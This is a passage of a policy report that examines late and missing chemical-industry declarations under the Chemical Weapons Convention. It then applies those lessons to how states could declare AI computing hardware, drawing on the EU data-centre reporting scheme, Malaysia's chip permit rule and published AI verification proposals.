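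The Council has shown little public interest in late declarations. The OPCW's record of its session in March 2026 has only one sentence on late industry declarations and lists no delegation that spoke about them. At the same session, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom used the formal procedure in Article IX to seek clarification from Russia. Their questions followed their finding that Alexei Navalny had died of poisoning in a Russian prison, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Benin, Chad and Mauritania had earlier used the procedure to question Sudan. The Council dealt with both cases under its agenda item on the use of chemical weapons. Members are therefore willing to question each other formally when they consider the matter serious enough.

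### Warnings of delay

States have become less likely to warn the Secretariat that they will be late. The table combines figures from several OPCW reports, with the 2017 row taken from the mid-2018 report and the 2023 row from the January 2025 report.

| Year of activity | States late with all or part of the declaration | States that told the Secretariat of difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 30 | 15 |
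| 2013 | 11 by the end of May 2014 | 3 |
| 2014 | 13 | 4 |
| 2017 | 12 | 2 |
| 2023 | 20 | 1 |
| 2024 | 21 | 1 |

The comparison is rough because the last two rows count only warnings that arrived by the deadline, while the earlier rows may include explanations that came afterwards. But the fall from one in two to about one in 20 is too large for the difference in counting to explain fully.

Ireland gave the only warning in 2024 and Denmark the only one in 2025. The three in 2026 came from Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore. A warning is useful even if it doesn't speed up the declaration, because the Secretariat learns that the state has something to declare. The states with the longest delays for 2024, such as Kuwait, Turkmenistan and Indonesia, gave none.

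States' explanations for late declarations reveal little about what help they need. Of the 15 states that explained their delays for 2011, 12 cited only logistical difficulties in sending the declaration. For 2013, all three states that gave explanations did the same.

### Help with laws and declarations

In October 2003 the Conference adopted a plan of action to get members to pass the laws and set up the National Authorities that Article VII requires, with a target date of November 2005. Many states missed the target, and the Conference adopted follow-up decisions in November 2005 and December 2006. A third, the OPCW's *Decisión relativa al cumplimiento de las obligaciones contraídas* (2007), recalls the first two and asks the Secretariat to keep reporting each year on national laws. The OPCW's *Report to the Conference of the States Parties at its Thirteenth Session* (2008) is one result.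 A decision of December 2009 continued the yearly reports, and the OPCW still produces them under it.

The members deliberately left penalties out of the 2003 plan. According to a leaked US cable from October 2003, published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, India and Iran were prepared to call national implementation an important obligation as long as the text did not refer to Article XII, which contains the Convention's penalties. This left the Conference free, according to the cable, to decide later whether to offer more help, allow more time or take punitive measures. In the follow-up decisions, it chose more help and more time.

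The help was also voluntary. In its decision of November 2007, the Conference asked the Director-General to contact states that were behind with their laws and had made their difficulties known. It encouraged these states to accept assistance "if they consider it appropriate". The request did not cover governments that had never replied to the Secretariat, although they may have needed the help most.

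To help states with declarations, the Secretariat runs courses and regional meetings and advises individual governments. It presented the Council's decision at nine events in 2012, including an assistance visit to Cameroon and three basic courses in The Hague, and at nine in 2024, including a workshop for Portuguese-speaking countries. Training continued with a course in Malaysia in April 2026. The number of events is a poor guide to their effect, since 39 states were late in the round after the 2012 events and about half as many in the round after the 2024 events.

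Few states have asked for help with their declarations. None did in 2012, when 28 were late, or in the first five months of 2014. A small office may not know what to ask for, and a government may not want to admit that it cannot do the work. The Secretariat has therefore approached some states itself. In early 2010 it began meeting representatives of states that had been more than 30 days late at least twice since the 2007 decision. By the end of 2012 there were 26 such states, and the Secretariat met ten of them that year.

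Personal contact seems to have worked best for initial declarations. Nine were outstanding at the end of 2012, and Somalia's became the tenth the following year. The Secretariat then concentrated on these states, and in early 2014 it met with all those that still hadn't filed. Haiti filed in May 2014, eight years late. By the end of May 2015, eight of the ten had filed. No state lost any rights in the process. But this success may not carry over to annual declarations, which take far more work.

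The OPCW's online filing system, the Secure Information Exchange, addresses the difficulty that late filers cite most, which is transmitting their declarations. By 31 May 2025, 93 states had filed their 2024 declarations, including nil declarations, and 43 of them (46 per cent) had used the system. Its use has grown since 2015, but the number of states filing on time has not risen. Including nil declarations, 78 states met the deadline in March 2014, before the system opened, and 76 met it in March 2025. Some of the 43 might have been late without the system, but transmission problems do not seem to explain why most other late filers missed the deadline.

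### Formal powers

Article VIII of the Convention requires the Secretariat to inform the Council of any doubts about compliance that arise during verification if it cannot resolve them with the state concerned. The Council then consults the state and can ask it to correct the situation within a specified time. If the Council considers further action necessary, it can inform all members, take the matter to the Conference or recommend measures. In particularly grave and urgent cases, it must take the matter directly to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council.

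Under Article XII, if a state does not do what the Council asked in the time allowed, the Conference can, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend the state's rights and privileges until it does. If banned activities could seriously damage the Convention's purpose, the Conference can also recommend that members take collective measures, such as sanctions. It must refer particularly grave cases to the United Nations.

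This wording does not limit suspension to cases involving weapons. A state that fails to send a required declaration breaches Article VI, so the Council could give it 90 days to file and then recommend suspending its vote. At least 28 of the Council's 41 members would have to agree. The Conference would then decide by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

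The treaty treats unpaid contributions more strictly than missing declarations. Under Article VIII, a member automatically loses its vote once its arrears reach the amount due for the previous two full years, unless the Conference accepts that the reasons were beyond the member's control. No automatic rule applies to missing declarations. Tonga's initial declaration was due on 28 July 2003 and was still missing almost 22 years later.

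The Conference first suspended a member's rights in April 2021, so it cannot have used this power over an industry declaration before then, and no such case is publicly known since. The nearest equivalent is the 2007 decision, in which the Council asked whole groups of states to file by a fixed date, much like the first step under Article VIII. Eswatini missed the date, but the Council is not known to have taken the next step.

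### Syria and the weapons deadlines

The suspended state was Syria. In April 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. In July the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks and any chemical weapons it still had, and to resolve the gaps in its earlier declaration of its weapons programme. Syria did not do so, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the organisation.

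An incomplete declaration was therefore part of the case against Syria, but it concerned weapons, and the members acted only after investigators had attributed attacks to the government. Syria still had to meet its other duties during the suspension, and it declared its 2023 trade in Schedule 3 chemicals in that period, after the deadline. Syria had not resolved the gaps in its weapons declaration when the government fell in December 2024, but a suspension of voting rights is a mild penalty for a government at war.

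The members dealt with missed deadlines for destroying weapons much more gently. Albania had until April 2007 to destroy its stockpile and finished that July, with no penalty. The final deadline for Libya, Russia and the United States was 29 April 2012, and it was clear in advance that all three would miss it. In December 2011 the Conference voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let them continue under closer supervision. Each had to submit a plan with a completion date and report on its progress. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

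These delays involved stocks of chemical weapons that the governments had declared and were destroying under inspection. If the members chose supervision over penalties in those cases, they are unlikely to suspend a country because its manufacturers have not reported importing triethanolamine, a chemical used in shampoo.

### Whether the 2007 decision worked

The average number of late filers rose from 36 over the six rounds before the Council's decision to 40 over the next six. The number fell to 22 only with the declarations for 2013, which were due more than six years after the decision.

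This is a harsh test, because the Council had also asked states that were sending nothing to start filing, and any that filed late added to the count. The Convention had also gained more than 40 members between 2001 and 2009. According to the OPCW, the number of states filing on time rose noticeably with the declarations for 2008 and then held steady. The decision may therefore have helped a little at first, but any early gain was small compared with that of 2014.

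The size of the later improvement depends on which edition of the figures one uses. The table's third column is based on status reports the OPCW issued between 2013 and 2015.

| Year of activity | Late filers, 2025 edition | Late filers, earlier editions | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 38 | 28 | 54 |
| 2011 | 38 | 28 | 55 |
| 2012 | 39 | 30 | 56 |
| 2013 | 22 | 20 | 71 |

For 2011 declarations, the January 2013 edition has ten fewer late filers than the 2025 edition, although both used a 31 December cut-off. The OPCW may since have added declarations that arrived after the cut-off. Its count of states more than 30 days late for 2011 rose from 15 in January 2013 to 21 in June 2014, which supports this explanation.

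The number of states that declare on time is more reliable, because late declarations cannot change it. After hardly moving for three rounds, it rose by 15 in one. It has stayed just below 70 in recent years, so nearly all of the improvement has lasted.

In June 2014 the OPCW reported that 89 per cent of the declarations for 2013 had been on time, compared with 65 per cent for 2012. The 89 per cent figure was premature because it covered only the 80 states that had filed by the end of May. Another 11 filed later, which lowered the rate to 78 per cent. The OPCW also reported that no state had been more than 30 days late, but those 11 were all at least two months late. Its finding that fewer states were repeatedly very late was based partly on the same early count.

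### What changed in 2014

The OPCW attributed the rise in punctuality to its talks with ambassadors and National Authorities, its training, and its constant follow-up by e-mail and telephone. But it was already sending reminders, running training and meeting with repeat offenders when punctuality was flat. The e-mails and telephone calls may have been new, since its January 2013 report did not mention them.

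Other explanations can be ruled out or are at least less likely. The online filing system opened only after the deadline of 31 March 2014, although some states had taken part in a pilot that ended in November 2013. The 2013 deadline fell on Easter Sunday, which might have delayed some filers, but just as few states met the 2012 deadline, which fell on an ordinary Friday.

Events in Syria are a more serious rival explanation, but the Secretariat's follow-up on the spring declarations fits the timing better. In October 2013, two months after the sarin attack near Damascus, Syria joined the Convention and the OPCW won the Nobel Peace Prize. Ministers who had never heard of the organisation may have started to take its letters seriously. But states were about as punctual with their forecasts for 2014, which were due that autumn, as they had been the year before. Thirty-six of 45 states were on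 time with forecasts for Schedule 2 and 3 plants, compared with 37 of 45 the year before. For Schedule 1 facilities, the number rose from 18 to 19. If the publicity was responsible, it had almost no effect in October and November and a large one by March.

The improvement also seems to have come largely from states other than the worst offenders. Of the 12 states that had been more than 30 days late for 2010, five were on time for 2011, when overall punctuality did not change. Of the 16 that had been that late for 2012, eight were on time for 2013. Half is not much better than five in 12, and a state that has an exceptionally bad year often does better the next year without help, so some of the success that the OPCW attributed to its meetings with these states would probably have happened anyway.

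The lists of states that filed on time also suggest improvement. Among states alphabetically up to Latvia, ten with something to declare were on time for 2013 but had not been for 2011: Argentina, Bahrain, Bangladesh, Brazil, Croatia, Estonia, Georgia, Hungary, Indonesia and Kenya. Côte d'Ivoire and Italy were on time for 2011 but not for 2013. Some of the ten may have had nothing to declare for 2011, but Argentina, Brazil and Hungary have substantial chemical industries and experienced officials. Eight of the ten were also on time for 2024.

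The data can't show whether reminders and phone calls led more states to declare on time. The Secretariat sent reminders to every member, so there is no group without them for comparison. It has not published a record of which states it called or when, and it judged the success of its own work. An independent evaluator with those records could check whether the states the Secretariat called improved more than the others. The figures also cover only punctuality, so some governments may have met the deadline in 2014 by sending less complete declarations.

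### Incapacity or shallow demands

Scholars of international law and politics disagree about why states break treaties and whether penalties would stop them. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that governments usually intend to keep the treaties they sign, because they negotiated the terms to suit their interests and because following existing rules takes less effort than reconsidering every decision. In their view, governments fall short mainly because the wording is unclear, they lack money or skilled staff, or changing a country's laws and economy takes time. They thought punishment was expensive and seldom helped, so a treaty organisation should clarify the rules, publish what each state does, offer help and keep asking for explanations.

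One of their examples, the early years of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, closely resembles the OPCW's problem. Only about half the members fully reported their consumption, and most of the rest were developing countries that could not produce the figures without help.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that most states comply with most treaties and seldom face penalties, but argued that this may be because most treaties require little. They called a treaty "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Each government has more to gain by cheating on a deep treaty, so the others need a stronger threat to deter it. If governments know they cannot enforce a deep treaty, they will sign a shallow one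 instead, and compliance will be high.

The more a government saves by not complying, the larger the threatened punishment has to be. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government saves $200,000 a year by not surveying its chemical importers, and there is a one in ten chance that other states will punish it. The punishment would have to cost it more than $2 million to make the survey worthwhile. If the saving were $20 million, the punishment would have to cost more than $200 million. If there is no chance of punishment, as has been the case with industry declarations, the size of the threatened penalty makes no difference.

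The backlog of initial declarations fits the Chayes view well. The states concerned were mostly small or poor, they gained nothing obvious by not filing, and most of them filed once the Secretariat concentrated on them. The view also fits the three-year delay in the United States' first industry declaration and the lack of an agreed definition of imports and exports until 2008.

Other parts of the record are harder to explain by incapacity. If that were the main problem, better laws and an easier way to file should have produced more declarations, but the number of states declaring activities has not risen. Denmark, Ireland and Singapore can collect the data but still file late. Their record fits the argument by Downs and his colleagues that states do what requires little of them, although that argument concerns more serious cheating than filing a few days or weeks late.

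Declarations also require few details from the plants that account for most inspections. An on-time rate of 77 per cent is not impressive for such modest requirements, and it excludes the states that send nothing, so it is not evidence that the Convention secures high compliance without penalties.

The improvement in 2014 is compatible with both views. Officials in Brazil and Hungary probably did not need training, but they may have needed someone to call and ask where the declaration was. Chayes and Chayes recommended such persistent questioning, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would not have expected a shallow duty to need more than that. Destroying weapons stockpiles is a better test because the obligation was deep and costly. Russia and the United States both missed the deadline and eventually finished without any penalty, which favours the Chayes view. But both also had their own reasons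 to continue, because they wanted to be rid of ageing and dangerous weapons.

On balance, incapacity better explains why some small states took years to file an initial declaration, and low priority better explains why some wealthy states are repeatedly a few days or weeks late. The public record does not show which explanation applies to states with long gaps in their annual declarations, such as Kazakhstan. It also cannot show whether penalties would work, because the OPCW has never imposed one over an industry declaration. A penalty for lateness alone could even make matters worse. It would have made Belgium liable for a declaration that arrived one day late, and it would have given a government that had never reported its imports, and whose omission nobody could prove, another reason not to report them.

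## What a state with little monitoring capacity could declare about its AI computing hardware

An agreement to limit or monitor the most powerful AI systems would need a record of the hardware they run on. Developers train and run these systems on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, and the chips and buildings together are usually called "compute". Members of the agreement could declare their compute every year, much as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their chemical plants.

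As of October 2026, no agreement between states appears to require them to declare their AI computing hardware. The closest equivalent is a European Union law that has made the operators of larger data centres report on their sites since 2024. The law is meant to save energy and does not require operators to report how many AI chips a site holds.

### What a declaration would contain

A compute declaration would need at least the five items below. A small government would have to get most of them from companies.

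| Item | What the state would report | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Location of each data centre above a set size | Planning office, electricity company |
| Power capacity | Power available to the computing equipment | Site operator |
| AI chips | Number of each model | Owner of the chips |
| Owner | Owner of the building and, if different, of the chips | Land register for the building, site operator for the chips |
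| Operator | Company that runs the site from day to day | Planning office, electricity company |

Power is easier to establish than the number of chips, but it gives only a rough idea of the computing hardware. An eight-chip server built around Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW), so a site with 500 kW for its computing equipment could run 49 of these servers, or 392 chips. The same site could instead run four racks of Nvidia's later GB200 system, each of which holds 72 chips and needs about 120 kW. Those 288 chips would match about 720 H100s, because each performs about two and a half times as many calculations per second as an H100. If the site hosts ordinary web servers, it may have no AI chips. A state that declared only power would report 500 kW in all three cases.

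Owner and operator need separate entries because several companies may share a building. In a colocation data centre, the operator rents out space, power and cooling, and customers install and manage their own servers, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). A local property firm could own the building, while a foreign cloud company owns the chips and rents them by the hour to a start-up on another continent. The property firm could report the power supply, but it might not know how many chips its tenant has.

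Even large economies depend on foreign companies for much of this information. Three firms from outside the EU control over 70 per cent of the European cloud market, according to the explanatory text of the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). An article by SOMO, a Dutch research and campaign group, *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, describes the big US technology firms as both major owners of data centres in the EU and the biggest customers of its colocation companies. A list of buildings and their owners would therefore understate how much of the hardware these firms control.

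### Where a small government could get the figures

| Source | What it shows | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | Sites with a large power supply, and the most they can draw | What the power is for; sites that generate their own | Low: a request to each electricity company |
| Building permits | Location, developer, floor area and often the cooling plant | Equipment installed later, or in an existing building | Low with a central register, higher if each town keeps its own |
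| Customs records | Importer, date, value and product code | Often the chip model; where the hardware ends up | Low for a search, higher for checking invoices |
| Chip makers' sales records | Model, quantity and first buyer | Resale and final location | Little money, but the company is usually abroad and may refuse |
| Cloud companies | Chips at each site, and which customers rent them | Hardware that other firms keep for their own use | Staff time, and a law if companies will not volunteer |
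| Satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment and expansion | Small sites, contents and ownership | Free for coarse images; high for sharp ones and people to interpret them |

The electricity company is the best place to start, because a large data centre uses far more power than most businesses. In a small country, one or two companies may supply every large customer. But a grid connection sets only an upper limit on the computing equipment, since some of the power goes to cooling and other uses. A site's total energy consumption is usually 1.1 to 2.0 times that of its computing equipment, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). A site with a 20-megawatt connection could therefore run 10 to 18 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 7,800 to 14,300 chips if all of it were H100 servers.

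Only the companies can narrow that range, and they may regard the figures as trade secrets. A government therefore needs the same legal power to demand figures, and the same confidentiality rules, as a National Authority needs for chemicals. But it would have far fewer firms to ask, because a small country may have only a handful of large data centres.

Satellite images are more useful for checking a list of sites than for making one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines them with building permits to estimate the power of the largest AI data centres, partly from the cooling equipment outside the buildings. The EU's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images, but each pixel is ten metres wide, which is enough to show a large new building but not to count its cooling units. No satellite would detect 400 chips in the basement of an existing office block.

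In an invented example, the electricity company lists 120 customers with connections above one megawatt. Officials recognise 105 as factories, mines, hospitals and hotels, and write to the other 15. Six of those are data centres, and two of the six have AI chips. The officials then search customs records and find a company that imported 40 servers for $12 million and installed them in a telephone exchange, where they draw about 400 kW. Two people could probably do this in a few weeks, but surveying several hundred chemical importers would take them much longer.

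### Customs codes for chips and servers

Customs officers classify computer hardware under the Harmonized System, whose six-digit codes also cause problems for chemicals. A processor on its own normally falls under 8542.31 (processors and controllers), a circuit board with processors on it under 8473.30 (parts and accessories for computers), and a complete server under 8471.50 (processing units). Some boards and servers fall under 8471.80, a code for other computer units.

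None of these codes separates AI hardware from other computer hardware. Code 8542.31 also covers the processor in a cheap laptop, and 8473.30 covers memory modules and many other computer parts. If a firm imports $5 million of goods under 8471.50, an official cannot tell from that record whether it bought 20 AI servers or a thousand ordinary ones.

Unit price can help an official find AI servers in import records. An ordinary server costs several thousand dollars, while one with eight H100s can cost more than $200,000, so the official could search code 8471.50 for units worth over $100,000 and read only those invoices. The results would include some mainframes and other expensive machines. Boards that arrive separately for local assembly would need their own search.

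A separate customs code for AI chips would be harder to write than the codes that several scheduled chemicals received in 2017. Phosgene has a fixed formula, but AI chips differ from other processors mainly in performance, and a chip that is fast this year may be ordinary in five years. Governments can add digits to the international codes for their own use, so a country could introduce a national code without waiting for international agreement.

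### How chips compare with chemicals

| Point of comparison | Scheduled chemicals | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Plants in dozens of countries | A few designers and very few factories |
| Identification | Paperwork or laboratory analysis | Model and serial number |
| Effect of use | Often converts the chemical into something else | The chip stays in service for years |
| Power needs | Little help in telling one plant from another | Large sites stand out in the electricity company's records |
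| Ownership | Usually the firm that runs the plant | Often a foreign firm, and often not the owner of the building |
| Place of use | Where the chemical is | Any country with a network connection |
| Resale | Distributors are hard to track | Resellers are hard to track, and small shipments can be very valuable |

The greatest advantage for anyone trying to count AI chips is that few companies supply them. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold outside China, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced ones, so a handful of firms know roughly how many chips exist. With triethanolamine, by contrast, an importing country may have to trace purchases from producers on several continents. But Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build servers, which then sell to cloud firms or distributors, so Nvidia's sales records may list a country other than the one where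 the chips end up.

Because chips last, officials can also check one year's declaration against the next. In a country that makes no chips, the figures should satisfy a simple equation:

chips this year = chips last year + imports − exports − chips scrapped

If the country declared 10,000 chips last year and has since imported 4,000, exported 500 and scrapped 300, it should now have 13,200. If its data centres report only 11,000, officials can ask the importers for the serial numbers of the missing 2,200. The same check is harder with a chemical, because officials would also need to know how much each factory had consumed. The chip check works only if the first year's count was accurate, because a site left out of that count could go undeclared for years while the totals still matched.

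AI chips, unlike chemicals, can be used remotely. A shampoo factory needs its triethanolamine on site, but an AI developer can rent chips abroad without importing anything. The country where the developer works would then have nothing to declare, and the host country could declare the chips correctly without knowing who was using them.

Declarations go out of date when chips are resold, and some buyers do not want to appear in any government's records. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand such chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Such a wide range suggests that trade records are a poor guide to where chips end up, even for a country whose imports the United States watches closely.

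### The European Union's reporting scheme

The EU scheme is a test of how well governments and companies can report on data centres when the law requires it. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, operators must report each year on sites with at least 500 kW of installed power for computing. The first three deadlines were 15 September 2024, 15 May 2025 and 15 May 2026, according to a guide by EUDCA, the industry's European association. Operators report each site's power capacity, floor area, and energy and water use, among other things. The database also has an indicator for server capacity, but no count of chips.

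By 20 June 2025, nine months after the first deadline, 770 data centres had reported. The European Commission's study put the EU total at 2,199, so coverage was 35 per cent. The consultancy EY carried out the study with the Austrian Institute of Technology and the Borderstep Institute. The table gives figures for some member states.

| Member state | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
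| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Poland | 87 | 36 | 41% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Portugal | 87 | 4 | 5% |
| Romania | 59 | 0 | 0% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All 27 members | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

The 35 per cent is the share of all estimated sites that reported. That total includes sites too small to have to report, so the figure is not a compliance rate. Of the 770 sites that reported, 608 were above the threshold. Compliance would be 28 per cent if all 2,199 estimated sites were above it, and 55 per cent if only half were. The total is also uncertain because it comes partly from Data Center Map, a commercial directory that may leave out some sites, since listing is voluntary. As with the Chemical Weapons Convention, nobody can calculate how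 many reports are missing without knowing how many were due.

Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no usable data in the study, although Estonia had supplied ranges for three sites. These six countries have 173 of the estimated 2,199 data centres. More than 1,400 data centres are missing from the results, so about seven in eight of the missing sites are in countries that sent at least some data. Italy, France, Spain and Germany account for 530 of the missing sites. Some missing sites are too small to have to report, but the pattern suggests that getting every country to take part would add only a small share of them.

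Sweden and Ireland did worse than Poland, so wealth does not explain who lagged. Ireland, which has one of Europe's main clusters of data centres, struggled to set up the systems for collecting the data. Germany and the Netherlands missed the deadline but sent data later, and Germany ended up with the highest coverage. A 2023 German law sets a lower reporting threshold of 300 kW, and having its own rules may have helped Germany, although the study does not test this.

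No member state could tell the study team how many data centres were on its territory. The team contacted authorities and industry associations in countries with few or no reports, and received one reply. Some operators had technical trouble with the database, especially when uploading data for many sites at once.

Colocation caused a more lasting problem. More than half of the data centres that reported were colocation sites, where tenants control the data on their own servers and contracts may forbid the operator to pass it on. Yet EU rules require the operator to collect and report figures on its tenants' equipment. The Uptime Institute (2025), which advises the data-centre industry, told the European Commission that this requirement "has proved to be unworkable". It also wanted separate figures for servers with ordinary processors and those with graphics processors, which most AI systems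 run on, because tenants may measure the two in different ways. The Commission's study noted that the server-capacity indicator may not capture the performance of graphics processors. These problems make that indicator, the closest the EU scheme comes to a count of AI chips, one of the scheme's weakest parts.

Operators had less trouble reporting basic facts about their buildings. All the reporting sites gave the year they began operating, 99 per cent gave a usable figure for floor area and 94 per cent gave one for installed power, but only 73 per cent gave the temperature of their waste heat. A figure counted as usable as long as it was not blank or an impossible zero. About 77 per cent of sites passed the team's check of whether their numbers were plausible.

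The study's averages suggest some large errors. The average site reported 17,075 kW of installed computing power, while the median was 1,287 kW. At full power all year, the average site's equipment would use about 150 million kilowatt-hours, nearly ten times the reported average consumption of 15.5 million. The medians imply that equipment ran at a little under half of capacity, which is much more believable. Some operators may have entered watts as kilowatts, much as kilograms and tonnes have been confused in chemical declarations. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute said that missing and poor data had prevented a clear understanding of energy use, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*.

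These figures cover only the first round, and reporting may have improved since. In September 2025 the European Commission published a user manual, a guide for reporters and answers to common questions, and by March 2026 it also had a list of national contact points, according to its page on the scheme. In September 2026 it published the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which will give each site of 500 kW or more a public energy label. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026), a legal briefing. The European Parliament and the member states have two months to object before the rules take effect.

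The law firm Linklaters expects that lenders and public buyers may use the labels (*Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, 2026), which could make operators more careful. But the data will still come from the operators, and the Commission is to consider partial audits only in a review due by the end of 2028. The July 2026 draft exempted data centres that support defence and civil protection. An AI agreement would have to deal with a similar exemption, and military sites might matter more to it than to an energy law.

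The EU may soon collect figures closer to those in a compute declaration. Under the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, the Commission and the member states would gather information on available computing resources, data-centre capacity and expected demand, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026). They would use it to find shortages and guide investment. The European Parliament and the Council of member states have yet to agree on the text, so it could change.

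### Which countries host AI compute

Researchers have tried to map the world's AI compute from public sources, and a small government could compare its own list of hardware with their findings. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu looked at where large cloud companies rent out AI chips, and found such chips in only a little over 30 countries. They also looked at who owns the data centres and who supplies the chips, because foreign companies may control compute on a country's territory.

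The study counts places where customers can rent chips, not the number of chips. It leaves out hardware that companies, universities and governments keep for their own use. So a country that is not on the map may still have hardware to declare, such as a university supercomputer or a private company's servers.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, describes an Epoch AI dataset of about 500 systems. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in the dataset and China 15 per cent, but the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. The rest may be distributed differently, because owners are more likely to publicise their largest systems.

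These maps are good evidence that a listed site exists but poor evidence that an unlisted country has none. A government can use Epoch AI's dataset to find data centres missing from its own records. The electricity company's list would probably be more complete for the smaller sites that a country with little compute is likely to have.

### Malaysia's permit rule for AI chips

Malaysia has begun to collect data on AI chips under an existing law. On 14 July 2025 its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin, or sending them through Malaysia, would need a permit. The Strategic Trade Act of 2010 lets the ministry control goods that are not yet on its list of strategic items. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before the shipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the same notice for transfers of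 Schedule 1 chemicals, and the figures that exporting and importing states declare for those transfers nearly always match.

The permits cover chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, but not chips that arrive and stay, so a Malaysian compute declaration would still need import records and reports from data centres. The permits would supply the export figure in the equation for a country's stock, and that figure is difficult to reconstruct once the chips have gone.

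Other states may find the rule hard to copy. Malaysia has a large electronics industry, a fast-growing data-centre sector that depends on US chips, and officials with years of experience controlling sensitive exports. It was also under pressure from Washington. In March 2025 its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the *Financial Times* that the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. A country with a few hundred AI chips would be under much less pressure and would have less to lose by doing nothing. If it had no trade-control law, it would also have to pass one, which could take as long as it has taken some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

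## Rules for compute declarations that allow for late and missing reports

Published proposals for verifying an AI agreement rely heavily on declarations, but they focus on governments that might hide hardware on purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments have also filed declarations late, left things out or never answered, often for ordinary administrative reasons. Drafters of compute rules therefore have to decide how to treat a missing report before they know why it is missing.

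### What published proposals ask for

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies declare which large groups of AI chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors or monitoring devices would then check that the declarations are correct and that no large group of chips is missing. Declarations of ownership are less sensitive than declarations of use, which would include the AI models themselves. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

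*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) leaves open whether an international body should check hardware directly. The body could instead check that each country has written common standards into its own law, or countries could send experts to assess each other, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for rules on money laundering. Governments would probably prefer these indirect methods because they protect secrets, but direct checks give more reliable information. An indirect check would also have little to assess in a country with no working regulator.

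The most detailed filing rules are in a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Each state would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to submit a register of its larger chip clusters, listing the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections, and would then update it at least every 90 days.

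In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. One counterpart is a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre. She rated it hard to introduce because no international body can yet require companies to submit one.

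Earlier work had already focused on where chips are located. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) first appeared in November 2024, and MIRI's *Summary* of it (2026) lists tracking chip locations as one of three example goals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds a register of chip locations in seven, including Wasil and colleagues' *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Five of the eight also include reports on how much compute is in use.

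### Who files

A treaty could require reports from governments, from the companies that run data centres, or from chip suppliers. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires them from governments, so one office without legal powers can hold up a country's declaration, as happened in the United States for about three years. Direct reports from companies would avoid that delay. But an international body cannot fine a company or search its premises, and many European data centres failed to report even under a binding law, so governments would still have to find the operators and make them report.

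The few suppliers are much easier to reach and can report even when the importing government does nothing, but they often know only the first buyer. Suppliers in countries outside the agreement might also refuse to report, which would leave their customers out of the supplier figures.

In the most robust arrangement, the government would be responsible for the declaration, operators would enter their own figures in a shared online system, and suppliers would report deliveries separately. This takes more work than a single report and will produce mismatches, but if one party failed to report, the hardware would still appear in another party's report.

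Baker and colleagues would also infer that a cloud company or host government that fails to report a violation could be complicit, because it should notice the violation before foreign inspectors do. This suspicion is reasonable when the government has a capable regulator, but it would be a poor general rule because a silent government may, like Somalia's, have no office to prepare a declaration.

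### How small a site to declare

Proposals differ widely on the minimum size of the sites they cover. The table gives their thresholds in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require a licence above the threshold. The figures for these two are conversions from the calculation speeds that Koopmanschap and Barten list.

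| Threshold | Proposal | Approximate power | A site of this size from outside |
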